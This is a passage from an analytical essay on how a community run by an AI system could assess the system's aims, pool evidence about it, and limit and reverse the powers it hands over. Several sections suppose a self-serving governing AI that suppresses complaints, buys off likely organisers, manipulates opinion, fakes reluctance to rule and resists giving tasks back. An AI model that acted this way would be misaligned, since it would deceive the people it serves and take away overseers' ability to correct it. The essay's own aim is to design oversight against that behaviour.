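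It took him years to find the others. In 2003, after the Post Office gave him notice, he set up a website to look for people in the same position. He wrote to the magazine Computer Weekly in 2004, and in May 2009 it published what he describes as the first article to combine several cases. That November, he and a few others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. About 555 people eventually joined the court case.

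The number of claimants did not prove that the software was at fault, because a network of more than 11,000 branches will produce plenty of honest mistakes and some theft. The Post Office argued that each claimant's case was substantially different, with no common theme. Fraser refused to treat the claims as about 550 unconnected ones, so the claimants got a trial about Horizon itself, with disclosure of documents and an IT expert for each side. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Fraser found that bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter a branch's records without the subpostmaster knowing. An appendix to the ruling, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), describes each bug and gives the years in which branches had experienced it.

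Pooling their complaints got the claimants access to evidence that no branch had, and that evidence decided the case. Before 2020, subpostmasters and their defence lawyers did not receive lists of known problems, according to Post Office Scandal's *Current Post Office Horizon IT issues* (2023). Months after the ruling, Computer Weekly's *Subpostmasters still in the dark about live Horizon errors* reported that the Post Office was still not telling subpostmasters about all the errors it knew of. The inquiry has yet to publish its detailed account of who knew what. Its five remaining volumes were still some months from completion in July 2026, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).

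### A fault and an aim

Horizon had no aim of the kind the settlement's members need to judge. It made mistakes, some of them in the branches' favour, and people at the Post Office denied that it did. Engineers can find a software bug in an error log and sometimes reproduce it. If the settlement's system has learned to favour the operator, there may be no equivalent log that a court could order the operator to hand over. Pooled reports might show that members lose most disputes over the operator's money, but members would still have to decide whether the cause was a bad aim or bad information.

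Horizon also could not react to the people comparing notes about it, because it did not carry their letters and had no record of who visited the website. The settlement's members can talk freely, but if most of them have drifted into using the system's own message service, and the system also handles all appeals, it could prevent them from pooling their evidence without deleting any messages. It could file twenty complaints about cold flats under "boilers", "windows", "billing" and "other", so that nobody sees a pattern. It could refund the three members most likely to organise a meeting. It could also talk people out of complaining, given how well AI systems now persuade.

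From the inside, most of this would look like good service, because a benevolent system would also refund an overcharged member quickly and answer her kindly. But it would then check everyone else's bill for the same error and tell them what it found. Bates suspects that the Post Office wrote off his loss to avoid controversy. Whatever the reason, the write-off did not help other subpostmasters with the same problem.

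### How much two hundred reports weigh

Suppose members do manage to talk, and all 200 report that the system treats people unfairly. Many of them may be repeating the same story, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than 200 independent reports.

Treat each report as a rough measurement of how the system behaves, with a variance of σ², and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors in any two reports. The average of *n* reports then has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, while the average of *m* independent reports has a variance of σ²/m. These are equal when

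m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so *m* is the effective number of independent reports.

| Correlation, *ρ* | 20 reports count as | 200 reports count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between reports is only 0.1, 200 reports are worth about as much as 10 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above 10. Members would do better to reduce the correlation than to collect more reports. Twenty reports with a correlation of 0.05 are worth slightly more than 200 with a correlation of 0.1.

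Treating dependent reports as independent could change what members conclude. If ten independent reports each favoured capture over benevolence by 1.5 to 1, together they would favour it by about 58 to 1. A member who started at 100 to 1 for benevolence should still think benevolence somewhat more likely. If she instead multiplied the ratios from 200 dependent reports as though they were independent, she would be practically certain of capture.

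Errors are correlated when people hear the same rumour, misread the same notice or catch one another's mood. This doesn't include agreement that comes from the truth, as when the system overcharges everybody and everybody correctly reports it. The subpostmasters' isolation had one good effect, because those who reported shortfalls in the early 2000s mostly could not have copied the story from each other. Someone who came forward after the 2009 article might have read about the others first, so her interpretation of events would count for a little less as evidence, though her till rolls would count for just as much.

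### When nobody complains

If members hear no complaints, they have to decide whether that is reassuring. Suppose the system has harmed either 20 members or nobody. All 20 would complain, but each complaint has an independent probability *b* of being stopped before it reaches other members. The probability of hearing no complaints is then *b*²⁰ if there was harm. Assume for now that it is 1 if there was none.

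If the channel blocks 90% of complaints (*b* = 0.9), the probability of silence despite the harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so silence is about 8 times as likely without the harm as with it. If the channel blocks 99%, the probability is 82% and the ratio is only about 1.2. Members who initially thought harm as likely as not would put its probability at 11% after the silence in the first case and at 45% in the second. They probably can't tell from their own experience which blocking rate is right. If they think the two equally likely, the ratio is about 2.

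Even the figure of 8 to 1 assumes that each complaint is stopped for a separate reason, such as one member's shyness or another's night shift. A system that carries the messages could instead block the whole topic, so that either all 20 complaints get through or none does. If there is a 90% chance that it blocks the topic, silence favours "no harm" by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

Even a well-treated community will produce some complaints, because people misread bills and resent fair decisions. If 200 contented members would normally make three mistaken complaints a month, an open channel would carry none in only about 5% of months, while a channel that blocked 99% of complaints would carry none in 97%. A month without complaints is therefore about 19 times as likely if the channel is blocked in this way, and it should worry members more than a few minor complaints would.

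The Horizon case gives some idea of how few of the people affected by a system may speak up. In 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for the redress schemes, roughly 18 times as many as had joined the court case.

### Approval that people fake

Members who say they are satisfied may not mean it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure *preference falsification*. Someone who depends on the system for her flat might praise the new roster in public and complain about it to her sister. Neighbours who also dislike the roster hear only her praise, conclude that they are alone, and praise it too.

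Kuran also explained why this kind of support can collapse suddenly. Suppose ten people work in the settlement's laundry, and each will object to the roster only once a certain number of colleagues have objected. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person objects alone. Nobody else will speak until there are two objectors, so the protest ends there, and the roster seems to have 90% support. Then one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins the first objector, which brings in the other person with a threshold of 2, then the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting.

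Only one person's feelings changed, and only slightly. Neither the 90% support beforehand nor the 90% opposition afterwards is a good measure of how much worse the roster got that week. A system that knows which members usually give up could also easily prevent the collapse in support by finding the woman who had the bad week and giving her Friday off.

### Approval that people mean

A secret ballot would help with faked approval, but members might approve sincerely because the system has misled them. *Informational Autocrats* (2019), by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, argues that many recent dictators rely less on mass violence than earlier ones did. They stay in power by using propaganda to convince the public that they are competent, and by censoring or buying off the better-informed minority who know otherwise. As evidence, the paper cites a decline in violent repression, rulers' efforts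 to hide the repression that remains, and a gap between the general public's and the informed elite's opinions of such rulers. This evidence fits the theory, though some of it could have other causes.

Their theory is about a ruler's competence, but a governing system could shape beliefs about its intentions in much the same way. The settlement's informed minority might be the bookkeeper who sees the invoices and the electrician who sees the boilers. Without threatening either of them, the system could give the bookkeeper a south-facing flat and the electrician a job that keeps him out of the boiler room. Members could privately ask people with this kind of access what they think of the system and compare their answers with everyone else's. If the people with access have a lower opinion of it, that is a warning, although there may be another reason, such as the electrician's annoyance at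 his new job.

High approval is evidence of good rule only if a bad system would have been less likely to get it. Suppose a benevolent system would get more than 90% approval in 60% of open polls, because people like to complain when it's safe, while a self-serving system that members feared might do so in 95%. A result above 90% would then favour the self-serving system by about 1.6 to 1. In a secret ballot of members who had seen the accounts, the self-serving system might get above 90% only 20% of the time. If the benevolent system's figure stayed at 60%, the same result would favour benevolence by 3 to 1. The 98% approval rate in one of Emergence World's towns therefore means little without an estimate of how likely a bad system would have been to get it.

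Members can also check whether reported satisfaction changes when conditions do. If the heating fails for a week in January and the figure stays at 94%, it probably isn't measuring satisfaction. If it drops to 70% and recovers after the repair, members have some reason to take later figures seriously.

### Collecting the reports

Members who want to pool their evidence should write down what they know before discussing it. Each could answer the same few questions, such as "Has a decision about you cost or saved the operator money?", and mark what they saw themselves and what they only heard from others. They should date the reports and attach bills or photographs. It helps to do this quickly, because records disappear. Bates could see Horizon's transaction logs for only a limited time, and his alliance later asked investigators to look at live cases as well as old ones because the data would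 be fresher. Mrs Stubbs, a subpostmistress, kept her own paper records of her shortfalls. A document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reproduces a passage in which Fraser judged her a careful and honest witness.

Someone who fears losing her flat may lie even in a written survey. Survey researchers can address this by having each member secretly toss a coin and answer "yes" if it lands heads, and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. If 120 of 200 members answer "yes" when asked whether the system has pressured them, about 100 of those answers are from members whose coin landed heads. The other 20 are from the 100 or so members who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of members have felt pressured. This estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the method can't show whose complaint to investigate.

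Written reports also don't remove errors that members shared from the start. If the system sent everyone the same misleading notice about rents, 200 people could write down the same mistake without having spoken to each other. Once discussion begins, rumours become the bigger danger. If one member says the system reads private post, forty people may soon report it as fact. Whoever collects the reports should ask each of the forty who told them. If they all trace the claim to the same man, their reports count as one, and somebody should ask him what he saw.

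The reports need a channel that the system does not run. A locked box and a monthly meeting would be enough for 200 people. The subpostmasters' official channel was their federation, the only body that the Post Office recognised as their representative. Bates quotes Fraser's finding that the federation was not independent and that the Post Office effectively controlled it. In a statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the federation's chief executive said that it should not have accepted and repeated the claim that Horizon was "robust" as often as it did. A channel that members run themselves can also fail if a few confident people take it over. The subpostmasters' alliance made its decisions by a show of hands, which is quick and friendly but, like an open poll, gives a nervous member a reason to hide her opinion.

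People who come forward are not typical, so members should also draw names by lot and ask those people directly. The system must not draw the names, because it could choose the happiest members. If 20 of the 200 members have suffered harm, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. So if everyone in the sample answers honestly and nobody reports harm, the result favours "no harm" over "20 harmed" by more than 100 to 1. This is far better evidence than a lack of complaints through a channel that blocks nearly all of them. The sample is much less useful when harm is rare, since it would miss both victims about 64% of the time if the system had wronged only two members. Some people also don't know they have lost anything, such as a man who never heard about the flat he should have been offered.

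Members can plant test complaints to find out how much a channel blocks. Twenty of them might each send a complaint through the system's message service at an agreed time, while a few others note what arrives. If 18 disappear, the channel is blocking about 90% of complaints. If all 20 arrive, members can be fairly confident that it blocks less than about 14%, and a lack of genuine complaints becomes much more reassuring. But a system that recognises the tests could deliver those and block the rest. Members should therefore use real faults that they have not yet reported, such as a dripping tap or a wrong bill, and include some on subjects the operator would rather keep quiet. An invented complaint about a neighbour would be a bad test, because the system might act on it. Members should also keep a sealed list of the tests, so that nobody later counts them as fresh evidence of harm.

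Finally, members can compare their community with a similar one. They can't conclude much from a nine-day wait for a repair until they learn that people in a settlement of the same size and age usually wait four. But the other settlement may differ in ways that matter, such as having newer boilers or a richer operator, or it may have the same problem. All Post Office branches used Horizon, so a subpostmaster who compared shortfalls with the next branch might have concluded that they were a normal part of the job. He would have learned more by comparing the years before and after Horizon was introduced, and the claimants did argue that their shortfalls began afterwards. If two settlements run on the same model, members should look for a third that runs on a different one.

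Checking many measures will produce some false alarms. If members track 40 independent measures, such as repair times and lost appeals, and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look suspicious even under a benevolent system. Members can guard against this by deciding in advance what would count as suspicious and by collecting new reports on any measure that raises an alarm. The chance that luck alone makes at least one measure look suspicious both times is about 10%. Collecting new reports delays help for members who really are being harmed, so a threatened eviction should be reported to someone who can stop it while the checking continues.

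## Deciding how much power to hand over

Members will never be certain of the system's aims, and work such as allocating flats and paying for repairs has to continue while they collect evidence. They therefore have to decide which tasks to give the system while they are still unsure. That decision depends on how likely the system is to have bad aims and on what members could lose.

### A limit for each task

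Let *p* be the probability that the system's aims are bad. Let *B* be what members gain by handing over a task if its aims are good, and *L* what they lose if its aims are bad, both compared with doing the task themselves. On average, handing it over gains them (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, the limit is 10%. If members could reverse the decision early enough to cut *L* to 1, the limit would rise to 50%. Members who put *p* at 30% could make the decision reversible and hand over the task now, instead of spending years looking for evidence that would bring *p* below 10%.

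Members should estimate *p* separately for each task. A paternalist system might be safe with the accounts but override an old woman's wish to stay on the third floor. *L* is an average, since a self-serving system may behave well for fear of discovery. The formula also treats a loss of 9 as nine times as bad as a loss of 1. If members could not recover from a loss, such as a family made homeless in January, they should give it more weight than its cost in money.

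Reversal can fail. If it works with probability *r*, the average loss is *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 9, and the limit changes as follows:

| Chance that reversal works | Average loss if aims are bad | Limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 0% | 9 | 10% |

To reverse a decision to hand over power, members have to notice the problem, agree to act, and succeed in taking the power back. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, reversal works only about half the time.

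Suppose the settlement's members put *p* at 16%, having had a clean report from an audit that the system probably recognised.

Letting the system allocate empty flats would free a committee's evenings, a gain of 3. A system with bad aims could do 9 of harm by rewarding its friends, so the limit is 25%. If a panel of members can move people back within a month, the harm falls to 3 and the limit rises to 50%. Members can hand over allocation with or without the panel. There may be only two evictions a year, so the time saved by handing them over is worth only 1, while a malicious eviction might do 24 of harm. That puts the limit for evictions at 4%, so the system can prepare the file but people should make the decision.

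The roof fund holds 84,000, and the system could save 6,000 this year by buying materials more cheaply. If it controlled the whole fund and had bad aims, members could lose all 84,000, so they should hand over control only if the chance of bad aims is below 6/90, or about 7%. Suppose instead that the bank requires two members' signatures to pay out more than 10,000 a quarter, and that members always spot a theft in the quarterly statement. They could then lose only 10,000, which raises the limit to 6/16, or about 38%. If the chance of bad aims is 16%, they should hand over the fund with the cap but not without it.

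*Communications.* Letting the system run the members' message service might save them 1,000 a year, but members need to talk to one another to notice a theft and agree to stop it. If members run their own channel, suppose they have a 90% chance of stopping a theft after one quarter and otherwise lose the whole fund. The average loss is then 17,400, and the limit for the budget is 26%. If the system carries their messages and the chance falls to 30%, the average loss is 61,800 and the limit is 9%. At a *p* of 16%, handing over the message service would therefore make the capped budget unsafe too. The extra loss of 44,400 would cost members about 7,100 on average, for a service worth 1,000. Counting only this effect, the limit for communications is about 2%.

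Members should therefore be slowest to hand over the tasks they rely on to correct mistakes in all the others. Besides communications, these probably include counting votes and hearing appeals, both of which the system already does in the settlement.

### What makes a power to remove the system real

Members might have the power to refuse a particular decision, leave the community, or replace the system. Any of these powers can be formally granted but not work in practice.

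Members have real power only if they can use it without the system's cooperation. If the system controls the locks, a family cannot refuse an eviction by staying indoors. The cap on the roof fund is worth having because the bank enforces it. If only the operator can reconfigure the system, members who vote to replace it still need the operator to agree. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this complaint about an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution of its Claude models. The company alone decided whether and how to use the answers, so the post describes the exercise as little more than market research.

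*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a European Union procedure that falls somewhere between a request and a veto. National parliaments can object that a draft law deals with something better left to them. If objections reach a third of the allocated votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments crossed that threshold over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it had done so because the draft lacked support among the member states' governments, so it is hard to tell whether the parliaments' objections stopped it.

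Members also have to know when to use their power. They could agree in advance to suspend the system's control of the budget if its accounts differ from the bank's by more than 5,000 in two successive quarters. Without a rule like this, members will argue after each bad quarter about whether it was bad enough to act on, and the system may join the argument.

If members take power back from the system, they must be able to do its work themselves straight away. Members who only review the system's rosters get practice in judging rosters but not in making them. Their comments could still sound sensible long after everyone has forgotten how to cover the night shift. Having members draw up the roster by hand for one month a year would help. Those rosters will probably be worse, and some members will call the exercise a waste of time, especially if the system has been doing well.

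Another safeguard is to let the system's powers expire unless members renew them. Then, if a blocked message service stops members from organising, the system loses its powers instead of keeping them, as it would if members had to organise to remove it. Rome gave its emergency dictators at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that his resignation depended on a community that expected him to give the power back and could punish him for keeping it, and that emergency powers have tended to expand when such pressures weakened. In the settlement, the bank mandate and the door codes would have to expire too.

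Leaving protects a member who has savings and somewhere to go, but it may not help her neighbours. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. If the settlement's bookkeeper moves out in disgust, for example, the remaining members lose the person who read the invoices.

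Sensay Island's override assembly currently fails these tests because it needs nine residents and the island has one. Even a full assembly would need to learn about the AI council's decisions from somebody other than the council, and to prevent the founder from reconfiguring the replicas after losing a vote. For now, the strongest veto probably belongs to whoever does the physical work. For example, the groundskeeper can block a ditch the council has voted for by refusing to dig it. That veto will weaken if, as the founder expects, AI systems start to pay contractors themselves.

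### When an offer to step down is evidence

A selfish system may also offer members an off switch, so the offer doesn't prove that its intentions are good. The economist Roger Myerson showed in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a selfish ruler may want to be easy to depose. In his model, a leader needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted to break that promise. If he answers to nobody, his supporters foresee this and he can recruit only limited support. He does better if he organises them into a court that could bring about his downfall, because he could then lose everyone's support by cheating one of them. The court works only if its members find out how he treats the others, since a leader who deals with each supporter in private can cheat them one at a time.

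A self-serving system that still needs the members' work has a good reason to offer them a switch, because they will cooperate more readily if they can punish bad treatment. A working switch benefits members whatever the system's motive, but the offer may be weak evidence of good aims.

A system's offer to be removable is good evidence of its intentions only when members are already fairly good at knowing when to remove it. Suppose staying in place is worth 20 to the system, and members will give it extra tasks worth 8 to it if it accepts a working off switch. A benevolent system expects a 5% chance that members will remove it by mistake, an average loss of 1, so it accepts. A self-serving system expects members to find it out and remove it with probability *c*, an average loss of 20*c*, so it accepts only if *c* is below 40%. If members would catch it only 20% of the time, both kinds of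 system accept, and the offer doesn't help members tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). If members would catch it 60% of the time, only the benevolent system accepts.

The offer becomes more informative once machines have replaced the members' labour. If their cooperation is then worth only 1 to a self-serving system, it accepts the switch only when *c* is below 5%. A benevolent system still has a reason to accept, because the members want it to. Members should therefore watch whether the system keeps the switch working once it no longer needs them.

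Reluctance to rule is much easier to fake. In an interview with Koenfucius, the chatbot Claude said that people should worry about an AI that is keen to rule, and that a good one would accept power only if asked and would make sure it could be handed back. Claude also said that good faith is far harder to verify than capability. This advice is sensible, but it has been published, so a self-serving system could repeat it word for word.

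Members learn more by using the power. They could start by switching the system off for a weekend, which would also test the switch. They should cut the electricity by hand rather than tell the system to shut down, because a shutdown that relies on the system obeying doesn't test the switch. If the shutdown works, *r* rises, and so does the limit on *p*, even if members learn nothing about the system's aims.

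A self-serving system might cooperate with a short drill because it expects to get its role back within days. Taking a task away for six months is a better test of its aims, particularly if a contract that matters to the operator is coming up. Members can see whether the files arrive complete and whether the system starts lobbying their neighbours to give the task back. Suppose 95% of benevolent systems and 80% of self-serving ones would offer to be removable, but 90% of benevolent systems and 30% of self-serving ones would hand back a real task with complete files. Members who start with a 16% probability that the system is self-serving would lower it to 14% after the offer alone, and to 6% after the handback alone.

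### What good aims leave unanswered

If members somehow learned that the system's aims were good, *p* would be zero, and by the formula they should hand over every task that brought any gain. Several political philosophers would still object.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master allows it. Similarly, a benevolent system might never evict anyone from the settlement unfairly, but if it could do so and nobody could stop it, members would still depend on its good character to keep their homes.

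The system's defenders might argue that it can't interfere arbitrarily if training has fixed its aims, much as a decent person can't bring himself to rob a friend. Pettit would presumably answer that members still don't control those aims. The operator might have some control, since it could retrain or replace the system. Pettit's remedy is to let people contest and direct the power over them, so a working right to remove the system would reduce domination as well as loss, even if the community never had cause to use it.

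In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Such a ruler would need to be all-seeing as well as good, but Mill's objection was to the effect on the people. He asked what sort of human beings could develop while a man of "superhuman mental activity" managed their affairs and they remained passive. He argued that people stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it, and that they have little reason to form opinions when those opinions change nothing. Mill thought a good despotism could be worse than a bad one in an advanced country, because it does more to weaken the people's habits of thought and action. In his example, the rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

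He also considered a despot who allowed a free press and open debate. Sooner or later public opinion would turn against the ruler. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he didn't, he would have to suppress the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel. The settlement's system would face the same choice the first time it was sure about something and a large majority opposed it.

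Mill's argument also matters to members who care only about results. If good government makes them less able to notice bad government, *r* falls while the system governs well. An operator could then change the system's aims with less risk of discovery than on the first day.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl argued against the old idea of guardianship, or rule by those who know best. He argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has shown, and that much of politics is not a matter of expert knowledge. An engineer can tell the settlement what a lift costs and how many people use it, but she can't calculate whether one woman's wish to stay near her friends is worth more than new drains. Dahl also distinguished between giving up final control over decisions and delegating them to experts, as a patient does when she follows her doctor's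 advice but remains free to change doctors.

Rost observes that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any person or human institution) might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have. The case against guardianship would then need other grounds. One is that knowing better does not give someone a right to command. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. Another is that members would still have to verify the system's virtue.

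### The case for handing over

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about the same choice for humanity as a whole. Both supporters and critics came to call the proposal *handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the mildest, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to a president or a general. In the next, citizens may elect an AI as head of government.

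Defenders of handing power to AI see the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution, and argue that automating it is in principle no stranger than automating rubbish collection. They add that human rulers can't be trusted either. A ruler with AI workers and AI soldiers would no longer need people who could refuse to help, so even an elected ruler could take power permanently. On this view, government by AI systems with good aims is safer than leaving AI systems under the command of people with bad aims.

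The limit formula ignores this point, because it compares the system with members who run things competently themselves. Suppose the alternative is a human manager whose aims are bad with probability *q* and who would then do harm *M*. Handing over is better if

p < (B + qM) / (B + L)

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, comparing the system with a manager who has a 20% chance of bad aims and could do 4 units of harm raises the limit on *p* from 10% to 18%. If AI tools let him do 9 units of harm, the limit rises to 28%. Members who put *p* at 16% would refuse the system under the 10% limit but accept it under the other two, so the argument is worth taking seriously.

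But somebody has to train the AI ruler. If that person has bad aims, the system may have them too, so *p* depends partly on human unreliability. The settlement also has other options, such as a committee whose members change every year and can't sign cheques alone, which would limit both *q* and *M*.

The main example used to argue for handing over power is an election in which one candidate is an AI that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and is more capable than its human rivals. This assumes there is no chance that the AI's intentions are bad. The example is a fair test of whether someone objects to rule by AI itself, because a reader who still votes for a human must have some objection besides the AI's aims. It doesn't help community members who have to vote without knowing whether the candidate fits the description.

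Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, just as people should use self-driving cars if they prove safer than human drivers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he also said the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

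Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea of handover in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. He was speaking for himself, not for the company. Ball thinks many people in the field expect humanity to lose its primacy and either welcome this or can't imagine an alternative. He argues that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and that she should not lose it because a machine is wiser either. His argument is about rights, so it applies even when *p* is zero. Ball admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside far more capable machines. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticised his lecture for offering little that was appealing in place of handover.

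Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover, but the only other plan he knows of that isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a developer at a large AI company who said that permanent rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. If extinction were the alternative, handing over would be worth it even at a very high *p*. The settlement's members can't justify handover this way, because their alternative is a committee and a paper roster.

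Ball also warns that each decision to delegate can be reasonable on its own while the decisions together leave people without effective authority. A small calculation supports him. Suppose each task handed over is worth 1 to members if the system's aims are good. If its aims are bad, each task is worth −1 if members reverse the handover and −9 if they don't. Suppose also that *p* is 16% and that each task handed over lowers the chance of reversal for every task by five percentage points, because members lose practice and information.

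| Tasks handed over | Chance that reversal works | Value of the latest task, judged alone | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 60% | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Members who judged each task on its own would keep handing over tasks through the ninth, since even that one looks slightly worthwhile. By then they would have lost about three quarters of the value they had after the fifth, because each new handover makes the earlier ones riskier.

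Rost describes three ways in which a limited mandate grows, and all of them could happen in the settlement. Members might add the laundry to the system's duties because it managed the water well. The system might take over housing during a flood and get members' approval afterwards. Or it might ask for medical files because heating affects health. Each needs a different remedy. Members could make the list of tasks difficult to extend, decide before any flood who may do what, and have somebody other than the system settle disputes about where a task ends.

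### Rost's six tests of authority

Rost collects six conditions for a legitimate governing institution and applies them to an imagined superintelligent system. The system has a limited mandate, people can formally override it, and it at least tries to do its job, so the failures below don't depend on bad aims.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Justifications that citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new theory |
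| Accountability | Openness, answers to a suitable body, and sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | A real ability to correct the system or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Effective means to contest and constrain its conduct | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority only where lower levels cannot cope | Structural failure that better design might fix |
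| Resilience | Limited damage if the institution fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes with the gap in ability, however people build the system. The subsidiarity test, for example, would no longer limit what the system takes on, because the system could always show that it would do a task better than the people below it.

Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination also tend to fail together, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate what the system does. People have to understand its reasons to accept them, judge its performance to hold it to account, and recognise an abuse to contest it. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, because they can check inflation for themselves and replace its head. Three independent checks that each miss an abuse 20% of the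 time will all miss it in 0.8% of cases, but if they all rely on one evaluator who is wrong 20% of the time, they will all miss it in 20% of cases.

Rost takes the tests from democratic and republican theory, and acknowledges the objection that a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. In reply, Rost shows that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, from central banks to an algorithm that American courts use in sentencing, which is some evidence that the tests can distinguish between institutions. But the verdict on legitimacy follows fairly directly from the assumption that people could not understand the system's reasoning even if they had all of it. Rost agrees that this failure becomes a technical problem if the reasoning is merely hidden, or hard to read with present tools.

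The settlement's system is more capable than its members, by a much wider margin in some areas than in others. Members may have no idea how it sets water quotas, but they can check the level in the tank. It is much harder for them to judge a thirty-year plan for the site, because the system also chooses the measures of success and may be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture what members care about. Rost suggests that a workable arrangement would restrict an AI system to areas where people can assess outcomes. That gives members a reason to let the system manage the water but do the long-term planning themselves, even if they think the system would plan better.

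### Whether advisers of their own would help

Members could try to regain the ability to evaluate the system that governs them by getting AI systems that work for them. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) wants people to use their AI systems to check one another's. Rost likewise thinks that several systems checking one another might reduce the danger of depending on a single one and ease the problem of domination. Legislators already use staff economists in a similar way to help them question central bankers. The legislators don't need to match the bankers' expertise, as long as somebody who works for them comes close.

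In the settlement, each household could have an adviser that reads the decision log and flags anything odd. If each adviser catches 60% of the bad decisions it can recognise, but 30% of bad decisions fall in a blind spot that all the advisers share, then one adviser catches 42% of bad decisions, three catch 66%, and ten catch 70%. No number of similar advisers could catch more than 70%. Members would gain more by adding a model from another developer, with different training, than by adding an eleventh copy of the same one. The same applies to the Parliament of Angels in Parekh's list, in which AI delegates vote for citizens, because two hundred delegates running on one model might amount to one vote.

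An adviser also needs bank statements and losing bids to compare with the published log. The members would have to pay for the adviser and run it on a machine that neither the operator nor the governing system controls.

Members can't see advisers' aims either, so the problem of trust remains, but it is smaller. An adviser has no keys or budget, so a bad one can mislead a household but can't evict it, and the household can replace it in an afternoon. In terms of the limit, *L* is low and reversal is easy. Members can also test advisers with planted bad decisions, much as they would test an auditor with planted aims.

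Members face a harder problem when the advisers disagree. Suppose one tells them that the sale of the north field is a fraud and another that it is the best offer they will ever get. AI systems are now so persuasive that members could easily side with whichever adviser argues better. They should ask both advisers to name a fact that would settle the matter and that a person can check, such as what a neighbouring field sold for last year. This works for land prices and boilers, but not for the thirty-year plan if the dispute depends on reasoning that no member can follow. Advisers therefore restore the ability to evaluate only in part, and they help least where Rost's problem is most serious.

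Advisers don't give members the power to act either. An adviser may quickly prove that an eviction is wrongful, but the family still needs a lock that the governing system can't change. If advisers helped members notice problems and raised the chance of a successful reversal from 50% to 70%, the limit on *p* for a task with *B* = 1 would rise from 17% to 23%, giving members with a *p* of 16% a little more room for error in their estimate.
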